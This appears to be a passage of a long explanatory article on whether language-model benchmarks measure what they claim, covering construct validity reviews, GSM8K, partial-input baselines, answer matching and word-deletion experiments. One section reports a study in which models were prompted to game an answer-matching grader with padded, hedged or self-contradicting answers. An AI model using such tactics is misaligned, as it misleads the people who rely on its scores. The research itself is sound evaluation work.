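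Evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4% of the papers. The bar was low, since a paper met the codebook criterion if its authors presented their own assessment of validity. Using real-world coding problems counted, as did suggesting that a design better captures users' intentions. The figure is therefore the share of papers that address validity at all, and some may do so badly.

Fewer papers make comparisons that would help a reader judge their claims, such as with the results of similar benchmarks (35.2%) or with human performance (32.4%). The paper also reports that 31.2% make a comparison with a more realistic setting, but most of these are benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic already. Only 23 benchmarks, about one in 20, compared scores with results from a more realistic setting, so for the rest a reader needs other evidence to know whether a high score predicts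 good work in practice.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. When one of the other papers reports that model A scores two points higher than model B, readers can calculate a rough standard error, but they need the individual results to correct it for questions that share a passage or for variation between runs.

The reviewers judged benchmark authors' claims consistent with the scope of their own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, and this was one of the questions they agreed on best (0.854). Overstatement seems to arise in other ways. A definition can be much broader than the benchmark's items, so a broad claim is still consistent with it, or other people can cite the score as evidence for something the benchmark's authors never claimed.

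The review stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialized venues outside mainstream AI research. Still, 33 of the papers it covers had only industry authors, and many more had some. Peer review probably filters out some weak work, so standards may be lower outside the sample, but the review has no data on that.

### Eight recommendations and GSM8K

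Bean and colleagues drew up eight recommendations from these findings, each with a short checklist. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, reports that one academic who reviewed the study called the recommendations, in some sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". To show how they work, the team applied them to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

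| Recommendation | What authors should do | What the team found in GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition, its scope and its parts | A clear definition, but no separate measurement of reading and reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Remove or test other demands, such as a difficult output format | A simple answer format, but the problems also require arithmetic |
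| Construct a representative dataset | Sample items systematically and include variations | Varied starting prompts for the question writers and checks by human annotators, but no reworded questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what comes from older datasets and what has changed | All items are new |
| Prepare for contamination | Look for the items in training data and keep some private | No private items, and no marker string to help developers keep the file out of training data |
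| Use statistics to compare models | Report the sample size and the uncertainty | A large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
| Analyze errors | Sort the failures and look for causes outside the construct | No error analysis |
| Justify construct validity | Connect the tasks and scoring to the definition, and compare similar benchmarks | A comparison with older math datasets, but no account of how the problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

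The GSM8K paper says its problems use basic arithmetic and are "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models". It attributes their difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. In an invented problem of this type, a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 rolls and gives half of the rest to a neighbor, and the model is asked how many are left. To get 13, it has to understand that "the rest" means the 26 unsold rolls, choose the right steps and calculate correctly.

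A GSM8K score doesn't separate reading, planning and arithmetic. Suppose a model understands 95% of the problems, plans the right steps for 95% and calculates correctly on 60%. If these successes are independent, it scores about 54%, and someone might conclude that it reasons poorly when its weakness is arithmetic. The GSM8K paper addresses this problem by giving its own model a calculator. But the calculator isn't part of the benchmark, so other teams may test without one and get lower scores for that reason alone. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as (12 × 8 − 70)/2, and having the scoring program evaluate it. To account for reading, they also suggest annotating how much each problem demands of each skill.

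A high score is less ambiguous in this respect, because a model that solves 95% of the problems without having trained on them must read, plan and calculate well enough for problems of this difficulty. The main threat to this interpretation is contamination. The team notes that models do significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, and thinks contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years.

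They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math questions. That claim needs little evidence beyond the score, because the items are themselves grade-school math questions, and anyone who suspects memorization can write new ones. The claim that a model reasons logically needs much more evidence, because logical reasoning also includes spotting contradictions and working out what follows from a rule with exceptions, and a set of arithmetic problems contains little of either. A reader can accept the first claim and treat the second as open.

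The checklist also includes a way to use wrong answers as evidence. If most of a model's failures on GSM8K were planning errors, that would support interpreting the score as a measure of reasoning, while mostly multiplication slips or misread sentences would count against it. Other researchers later sorted GSM8K errors into types and used the results to improve models.

### A study that filled in the checklist

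Bean and colleagues suggest that authors include the completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skip. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) does both. It tests whether language models can do more than reproduce superficial patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together, by having them write in invented languages from descriptions without examples.

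One task was to write a story in a language built from rare English letter pairs. In a control condition, the prompt contained the same pairs, but the task was to write an ordinary English story. The rare pairs made up a median of 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's invented-language stories and 0.2% in the control stories. Including the pairs in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the model use them.

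Some of the checklist entries are thorough. The team defined the phenomenon it was testing as rule-following visible in the output, which excludes anything a model might represent internally but fail to express. To check for contamination, the team searched eight training corpora for 19 phrases from its prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

Other entries are less thorough. The team kept no private items, had not yet found uncertainty estimates "particularly applicable", and postponed its error analysis to a second paper. It wrote three versions of each prompt to check whether wording affects the results, but had not finished that analysis, and a copying error made two of the versions identical for one task.

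The entry for representative sampling is "not applicable", which is defensible because the paper's main claim is that models sometimes follow such rules, and a few clear successes can support that even if the tasks are unusual. The same entry would be unacceptable in a paper about how well models follow rules in general. The entry on uncertainty is harder to defend. The team ran significance tests on individual tasks, but it ranks its five model setups by overall performance without giving intervals for those scores. It does label some of these comparisons exploratory.

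Zimmerman and colleagues used the checklist after they had planned the study and written the rules, whereas Bean's team recommends using it early in the design, when gaps are still easy to fix. Even so, readers of Zimmerman's paper can find the open problems together in an appendix. For a benchmark without such an appendix, they would have to work out most of these problems themselves.

### Has practice changed?

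The review came out in November 2025, so its effect on benchmark authors should be visible in papers from 2026. *CRAwLeR* (2026), for example, introduces a benchmark for finding legal texts. It adopts the review's definition of construct validity and uses it to criticize how earlier benchmarks chose their items and set the boundaries of their construct. This shows that some benchmark authors are using the review's ideas, but a single example doesn't show how common this has become.

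*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) provides broader data on statistical reporting. It audits 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 that compare systems using an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Between 46% and 67% of these papers report some kind of uncertainty, and fewer than one in four state whether the authors ran the evaluation more than once. The share reporting uncertainty is much higher than the review's 16.0%, but the difference does not show improvement over time, because Anand's papers overlap in time with those in the review, cover only judged comparisons, and include many that use benchmarks rather than introduce them.

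An error bar can also leave out the most important source of error. Judges differ in which systems they favor, and adding test items does nothing about that. If σ_s² is the variance due to real differences between systems and σ_sj² is the variance due to judges favoring different systems, then the reliability of scores from a single judge can never exceed

σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²),

however many items there are. For MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions, Anand estimates this ceiling at 0.60 with a panel of nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current ones. The conventional minimum is 0.8. These ceilings apply when a judge grades each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 5. When the judge instead chooses between two answers, the ceiling rises to 0.986, but a system then wins 8.6 percentage points more often if its answer comes first.

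On the five-point scale, the smallest difference that a typical setup can detect is between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in the published papers that Anand examined was 0.28 points.

Most evidence about AI companies dates from 2025, before they could have responded to the review. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting such evaluations. All three companies used versions of the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the reports on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. The standard has seven criteria that none of the reports met.

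Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of these 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so readers could rarely use them to compare rival models. Developers also gave the same benchmark different meanings. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Readers who see only the new label get little benefit from a careful definition in the original paper.

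Baack and colleagues read the original papers for the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and found that all of them distinguish knowledge from reasoning but none defines the difference. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Its creators meant it for experiments on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, yet it often appears in announcements as a test of reasoning.

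Published criticism had little visible effect on which benchmarks developers chose. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after this report. However, announcements are marketing, and the study excluded the more technical model cards, where developers might have mentioned the problem.

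*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent data on reporting, drawn from about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run was missing. The settings most often missing were the maximum length of the reply and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. In those cases, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

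The same database records very little of what a reader needs to judge validity, such as a benchmark's goals, definitions and known limitations. The median benchmark has about 3 of 28 fields filled in. This probably understates how much authors document, because the team found matching records in its main source of documentation for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the missing information may be in papers that nobody has entered yet.

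The missing settings matter most when results disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these groups, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the organizations ran different tests or got different results on the same one.

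## Answering test items with the question withheld

If a benchmark measures a capability, a model should do badly without the part of each item that requires it. A partial-input test checks this by giving the model only one component of each item, such as the answer options without the question, and scoring its answers with the usual key. A model that sees only the options should score about as well as random guessing. If it does much better, something in the options is helping it.

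*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the original procedure. Researchers decide which part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. With a large language model, they can skip the training and put the reduced item in a prompt, so anyone with black-box access can run the test. They then compare the score with random guessing or with a majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

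### A hypothesis without its premise

The test became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Many researchers treated success at this task as evidence of language understanding because it seems to require comparing the meanings of the two sentences.

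To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, online workers read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label (entailment, neutral and contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives the example of a caption in which a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one is that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for them.

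Many of the workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses made the caption vaguer to get an entailment, added a purpose to get a neutral sentence, and added a negation to get a contradiction. As a result, a simple classifier given only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. "Nobody" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, and "outdoors" with entailment. The instructions may have contributed to these habits, since their sample entailment changed dogs in a field to animals outdoors.

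In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. On one of them, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6%. They point out that such a model can succeed in two ways. It can use knowledge of the world, which is arguably part of understanding language, as when it guesses "entailment" for a true statement in a science dataset that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes. It can also merely use a habit of the people who wrote the data, as when it guesses "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody".

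Natural language inference data written by language models also contains cues to the labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could label model-written hypotheses without the premises.

### Options without a question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open-weight models a few worked examples and then only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. Their largest lead, 33 percentage points, was on HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which people wrote the correct answers and a model generated the wrong ones. Differences in style between the two could be enough to tell them apart.

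To check for memorization, the team gave the models each question with the correct answer copied into all four options, or with the options left blank. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and at best the models barely beat the baseline. This check would miss a model that remembered the wording of an answer but not its letter.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 stronger models. They used 1,000 random items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (57 subjects, mostly at college level) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 fields). In the prompt, they told the models that the question was missing and to use any strategy necessary. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, reached 55.7% on ARC.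 A model would get about the same score by answering 41% of the items correctly and guessing at random on the rest.

Step-by-step reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models were given complete items, but in only 15 when they were given just the options. On ARC without the question, it raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 46.4% to 52.9%. Longer reasoning raised the model's score only slightly.

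The team sorted 180 written reasoning traces on ARC by strategy. In some, the model recalled a fact showing that one option was true in itself, or eliminated options that contained false statements. In others, it noticed a pattern across the options or guessed the missing question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model guessed that the question was which of these is a renewable resource, and chose trees. The team called a fifth strategy shallow because it used none of the skills the items test. One model, for example, picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow traces were more likely than the others to end in a wrong answer.

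When a trace contained a guess at the question and the final answer was correct, the guess matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the answer was wrong, the guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. In the 2024 study, a Llama 2 model had to write a question before answering, and its question matched the original in 42% of comparable cases where the answer was correct. The newer models may have seen some of the items in training, although none of their guesses repeated a question word for word.

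These figures depend on written reasoning, which may not show how a model reached its answer. The team ran three checks and found that most models, when they reasoned, usually kept the answer they had given without reasoning. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify from a trace which option the model had picked. When the team planted an oddity among the options, such as a duplicate or the word "banana", the models either mentioned it or changed their answer. A trace could pass all three checks and still be a justification for an answer the model had reached some other way, so the team treats the traces only as "soft evidence".

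### Changing one option

One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, a reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the correct answer is the car engine, because it burns fuel. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose the engine, but its reason was that the other three belong in a kitchen.

Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which made all four options things that belong in a kitchen. A gas stove also burns fuel, so anyone who knows what an exothermic reaction is can still answer the question. The model, again without the question, picked the glass bottle because it grouped the other three as things that heat or preserve. The original item broke a standard rule for exam writers to keep the options similar in content.

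This result comes from one item and one model, and a blind guesser would also get the new version wrong three times out of four. The team did not try the fix on a whole benchmark. The new item still has an odd one out, but it is now a wrong answer. A researcher could therefore give a model both versions, with the question included, to check whether it is choosing the odd one out. A model that picks the stove isn't, while one that picks first the engine and then the bottle probably is.

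### How much the options give away

Prompting shows only what a model can already do with the options. To find out how much information the options contain, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training set if it had one and half of the test items otherwise, then measured the model's accuracy on held-out items.

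| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone | Share known if the rest are blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The last column is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the chance level, so that benchmarks with different numbers of options can be compared.

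Two of the worst results come from attempts to repair older benchmarks. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag. Without the question, models that are only prompted find it harder than HellaSwag, but after training, Qwen3-4B did even better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA v2 has only two options per question because critics had shown that picking the odd one out of four options often gave the correct answer.

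Adding wrong options doesn't necessarily stop models from answering correctly without the question. MMLU-Pro's developers used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten, which lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, yet accuracy from the options alone rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. In one of its biology items, the correct answer lists six cell components and every other option lists three. In a chemistry item, nine options are in joules per kelvin and the correct one is 0 with no unit.

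Without any training, Qwen3-4B scores only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the options. The other 18 points in its trained score come from cues it used only after training on them. The table therefore describes the benchmarks and doesn't show how far a particular model uses these cues.

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found that accuracy was also significantly above chance on six video benchmarks when the model was not given the video.

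### Does this discredit the full score?

People often take such results to show that a benchmark doesn't measure what it claims to. Their argument has three premises:

1. Models pick the correct option well above chance without the question.
2. If a model can pick the correct option without the question, it can do so without the capability.
3. If a model can answer an item without the capability, its correct answer to the full item does not come from the capability.

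If all three premises are true, the score on the full items does not measure the capability. The evidence for the first premise is strong, but the other two are open to objections.

The model that guessed the question about renewable resources had to know which of the four options is renewable, and that knowledge is what the item tests. It also had to guess what an examiner would ask, a skill the item isn't meant to test. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success with only the options isn't always a flaw.

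The strength of this objection depends on the construct. School science questions are fairly easy to reconstruct because they draw on general knowledge. In the hypothetical logic puzzles, the facts about who works on which day are arbitrary, so nobody could infer them from the four conclusions. A model could still use a little logic to rule out a conclusion that implies one of the others, since it can't be the only correct one. But the model can't combine facts it doesn't have, so a high score without them would be strong evidence against the benchmark.

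The third premise is that a model that can use a shortcut does use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. If the rest of each example is missing, the person has to rely on the giveaways, but if they see the full examples, they may still learn to do the task properly.

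Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether RoBERTa, an older language model, uses the context after being trained on SNLI and a related dataset. They chose examples that a model could label from the hypothesis alone or from simple word patterns, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original caption has her walking an ox through a green field, and the new caption puts her on the ox in the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa saw both sentences and gave the new label at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change. The exception was neutral to entailment, at 42%. They call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs" because the model might be ignoring the context,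 but the test can't show that it is.

Gururangan and colleagues had been less charitable. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But pairs with obvious cues may also be easier in other ways, and the same doubt applies to multiple-choice items, where *BenchMarker* (2026) finds a similar gap. A better test changes only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that look for the error in a record of an agent's work. It moves a cue within the record but leaves the error in place, so any change in the answer comes from the cue.

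Even without such an experiment, comparing the two scores puts an upper limit on how much of the full-item score cues can explain. If a model solves 900 of the 1,000 logic puzzles with the facts and 400 without them, it solved at least 500 only when it had the facts. We can't tell whether it used the facts on the other 400. Balepur and colleagues found wide gaps between the two scores on ARC and MMLU, so cues in the options can't fully explain the full-item scores on those benchmarks. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini and two other models that answered without reasoning did about as well with the options alone as with the full item, so their scores may reflect little besides cues.

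Piercy and colleagues tested whether answer options influence how a model works through an item. They used three agents that search a video in several steps before answering, and gave them the options either at the start or only after the search. Across 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy differed by at most 3.4 points between the two conditions. The options seem to have made little difference to what the agents found, although they could still help with the final choice.

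### When the test finds nothing

A benchmark can have shortcuts even if a model does no better than chance without the question, because some shortcuts are visible only when two parts of an item appear together. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case from SNLI. They made three copies of each pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label, such as the single word "Entailment". A model given only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that is also given the premise can get every answer right by copying it.

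Testing the premises alone would reveal this trick, so the team built a second dataset with a pattern that neither premise-only nor hypothesis-only testing can detect. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, chosen so that the two together always determined the label but neither did alone. With A in the premise, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. With C or E in the premise, B, F and D stood for different labels.

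The team also looked for such shortcuts in the real SNLI. Their classifier got 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only classifier's errors. In one example, the classifier labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it saw the noun "camera", probably because people in captions tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a human reader, but this is debatable for another of their examples, in which the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys.

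Logic puzzles could have the same problem. If the correct conclusion were always about the last person named in the facts, a model shown only the conclusions would have to guess, but a model shown the whole puzzle could use the pattern to answer without reasoning.

A model can also fail a partial-input test because of the prompt. Balepur and colleagues instructed models to use any strategy necessary. When they used a standard prompt instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on ARC with only the options shown fell from 53.5% to 49.1%. They attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer. If a model declined more often, its refusals could hide a shortcut completely.

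### Removing or pooling the options

As a remedy, Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model gets the question without the options and writes an answer in its own words. A second model then checks whether this answer matches the reference answer from the key. This is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the question.

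They tested the method by using Scott's π to measure its agreement with reliable grading. Like the kappa statistic in Bean and colleagues' review, π is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it estimates chance agreement from how often the two graders pass an answer. The first test used difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose free-form answers a program can check. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached 0.26. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, team members graded answers by hand, and the best matchers agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

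The 0.26 comes from comparing picking the correct option with producing the answer unaided, and it shows that these are different tasks. Which one matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can answer patients' questions, the relevant task is producing the answer, because patients don't supply options. Answer matching doesn't correct for contamination, since a model can write down an answer it has memorized.

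Many questions don't work without their options, either because they ask "which of the following" or because they would have several correct answers. An automatic filter for questions that a model could answer without options cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to about 5,500. Law, history and psychology lost many questions, while subjects with numerical answers kept more. The free-answer version may therefore allow fewer shortcuts but cover less of the construct.

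To test whether a model could fool the matcher, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026, *Gaming the Answer Matcher*) prompted two models to write needlessly long answers, offer several answers when unsure, or follow the correct answer with a contradictory one. These tactics mostly lowered the scores. The exception was a small matcher, Gemma 2 2B, which was far too lenient on GPQA Diamond and sometimes passed every answer in a group. The tactics were fixed prompts, and a developer who trained a model against a matcher might find more effective ones.

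The choice of grader can change a score even if nobody is trying to cheat. Piercy and colleagues had two models rate the same free-form answers to questions from a video benchmark, NExT-QA, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a pass mark of 80, one grader passed 63.2% of the answers and the other 54.0%. Graders may disagree less when they only decide whether an answer matches, but comparing models still requires the same grader for all of them.

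Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the options and don't need a grader. They pool the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and ask the model to assign an answer to each question. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 options, and most of the wrong ones are plausible answers to something in the passage. A model that recognizes the correct answer should do as well as before, but one that relied on eliminating three weak alternatives should do worse.

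Every model tested lost accuracy. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list of answers doesn't itself seem to be the cause, because when the team filled the list with answers to questions about other passages instead, every model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

Pooling makes elimination harder, but a model may still be able to answer without reading the passage. On RACE, a set of school reading tests, models without the passage kept an average of 57% of their multiple-choice accuracy and 63% of their pooled accuracy.

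## Deleting classes of words from test items

Word-class ablation deletes all the words of one grammatical class, such as nouns, from the test items. Unlike a partial-input test, which removes a whole component of each item, it leaves every component in place. If a benchmark tests whether a model understands sentences, accuracy should fall sharply when the sentences stop making sense.

### Sentences without nouns

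Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. They used a tagger, a program that labels each word's part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner, and deleted every word with a chosen label. They kept the original answer key, ran the test again, and compared accuracy on the altered items with accuracy on the originals.

The main dataset was MNLI, a natural language inference benchmark like SNLI, with about 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations and travel guides. Without nouns, one premise reads "The intends that with appropriate in developing this" and its hypothesis "The discourages to consult with any". BERT, an early language model, still labeled this pair correctly as a contradiction after training on the intact MNLI. Its accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%, while random guessing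 would give about 33%.

Some of the shortened pairs still make some sense. BERT also correctly labeled "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a" as a contradiction, and a careful person probably would too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. To know how surprising 69.8% is, a researcher would need people's scores on the same pairs without nouns.

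How far a score falls depends on more than the number of words deleted. Deleting 32,921 determiners ("the", "every") lowered BERT's score by 4.4 points, while deleting 17,639 adverbs lowered it by 11.3. One likely reason is that taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs.

The team repeated the experiment on ANLI, a dataset built to resist shortcuts. In three rounds of increasing difficulty, its annotators saw a premise and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that a strong model would label wrongly. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, fell from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first round when the nouns were missing. The team concluded that ANLI is the better test of inference.

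*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests. Without nouns, RoBERTa's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%, but the correlation between its judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical and the answer key fell from 0.64 to 0.18.

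RoBERTa can still get some items right without their nouns, partly because useful words remain. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, 76% of the noun-less pairs it got right still contained a word in one sentence and a paraphrase of it in the other. RoBERTa could also recover some of the deleted nouns. It correctly guessed the first deleted noun 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were deleted too, and 34.1% of the time when only that noun was deleted.

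Whether the words left after deletion are shortcuts depends on the construct. A review that calls a film "awful" is still negative without its nouns, and noticing the word "awful" is a large part of recognizing sentiment. In inference, by contrast, the answer is supposed to depend on how two sentences relate.

### Eight newer models

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated these experiments with eight large language models. Four have public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3. OLMo 3's training data are also public. The other four are hosted: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Grok always reasons before it answers, while the other seven models answered directly.

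The researchers changed the items in 19 ways. They deleted one word class, kept only certain classes, shuffled the words, or removed the premise. They tested the hosted models on a core set of nine changes, except for Grok, which they tested on fewer changes and only 400 items per task. For MNLI and ANLI, the prompt gave the premise and hypothesis and asked for one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction.

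### Measuring what remains

Drops in accuracy are hard to compare between benchmarks because accuracy that starts closer to chance has less room to fall. In the 2021 study, RoBERTa lost 12.0 points on ANLI's third round without nouns, slightly less than the 13.9 points BERT lost on MNLI. But RoBERTa had started at only 44.4% and ended at 32.4%, about what guessing would give.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report the share of above-chance performance that a model retains,

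R = 100(s_pert − c)/(s_clean − c),

where s_pert is the score on the changed items, s_clean is the score on the originals, and c is chance. R is 100 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model falls to chance. BERT's R on MNLI was 72, while RoBERTa's on ANLI's third round was slightly below zero.

Subtracting chance makes a large difference. *Unmasking the Limits of Large Language Models* (Matsuzaki and Sato, 2024) replaced content words with codes and divided the new accuracy by the old one, without subtracting chance. By that measure, a model that falls from 80% to 25% on a four-option test keeps 31% of its performance, but its R would be 0 because guessing also gives 25%.

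Raw accuracy can also mislead when a model gives the same answer to almost every item. With nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52% on the originals. Its R based on raw accuracy was only 22, which corresponds to about 42% correct. But its answer probabilities might still distinguish the three labels, even if the same label nearly always has the highest probability.

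To check for this, the team used centered accuracy. For each kind of change, they averaged each answer word's score over all the items, subtracted that average from the word's score on every item, and took the word with the highest result as the answer. Suppose the average log-probabilities on items without nouns are −0.2 for "neutral", −2.5 for "entailment" and −2.8 for "contradiction", and one item gets −0.4, −1.6 and −3.0. The raw answer is "neutral". Subtracting the averages gives −0.2, +0.9 and −0.2, so the centered answer is "entailment", to which the model gave a much higher probability than usual.

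With this correction, DeepSeek's R rises from 22 to 49. About a third of the apparent loss (27 of 78 points) therefore came from a shift towards one answer rather than from lost information. The correction doesn't use the answer key, but it assumes that no label is much more common than the others. The corrected R reflects what the model's probabilities contain, and someone who sees only the model's text still gets the uncorrected answers.

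OLMo 3 32B was less biased. Its raw accuracy on MNLI fell from 89.3% to 69.8% without nouns and its centered accuracy from 90.8% to 73.3%, so

R = 100(73.3 − 33.3)/(90.8 − 33.3) ≈ 70.

On ANLI, its R averaged 19 over the three rounds, and its centered accuracy fell from 64.0% to about 39%, only six points above chance.

Another scoring problem arises when models write their answers freely, because a program may fail to find the answer in the reply. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, deleted word classes from five benchmarks and counted any answer their program couldn't find as wrong. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 5.7% when only nouns and numbers remained. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of its replies probably contained no recognizable yes or no. Even on intact GSM8K problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4% with the experiment's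 prompt and 95.1% with another that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer line.

GPT-4o's results on GSM8K are easier to interpret because it solved 89.8% of the intact problems with the same prompt. It solved 74.4% without function words such as "the" and "of", 22.1% with only nouns, verbs and numbers, and 5.8% with only nouns and numbers. The deletions often remove information needed to solve the problem. The baker problem with only its nouns and numbers reads roughly "baker 12 trays 8 rolls 70 rolls rest neighbor", and a reader can't tell whether the baker sold or bought the 70 rolls.

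### MNLI and ANLI compared

The table gives R for OLMo 3 32B, from centered accuracy.

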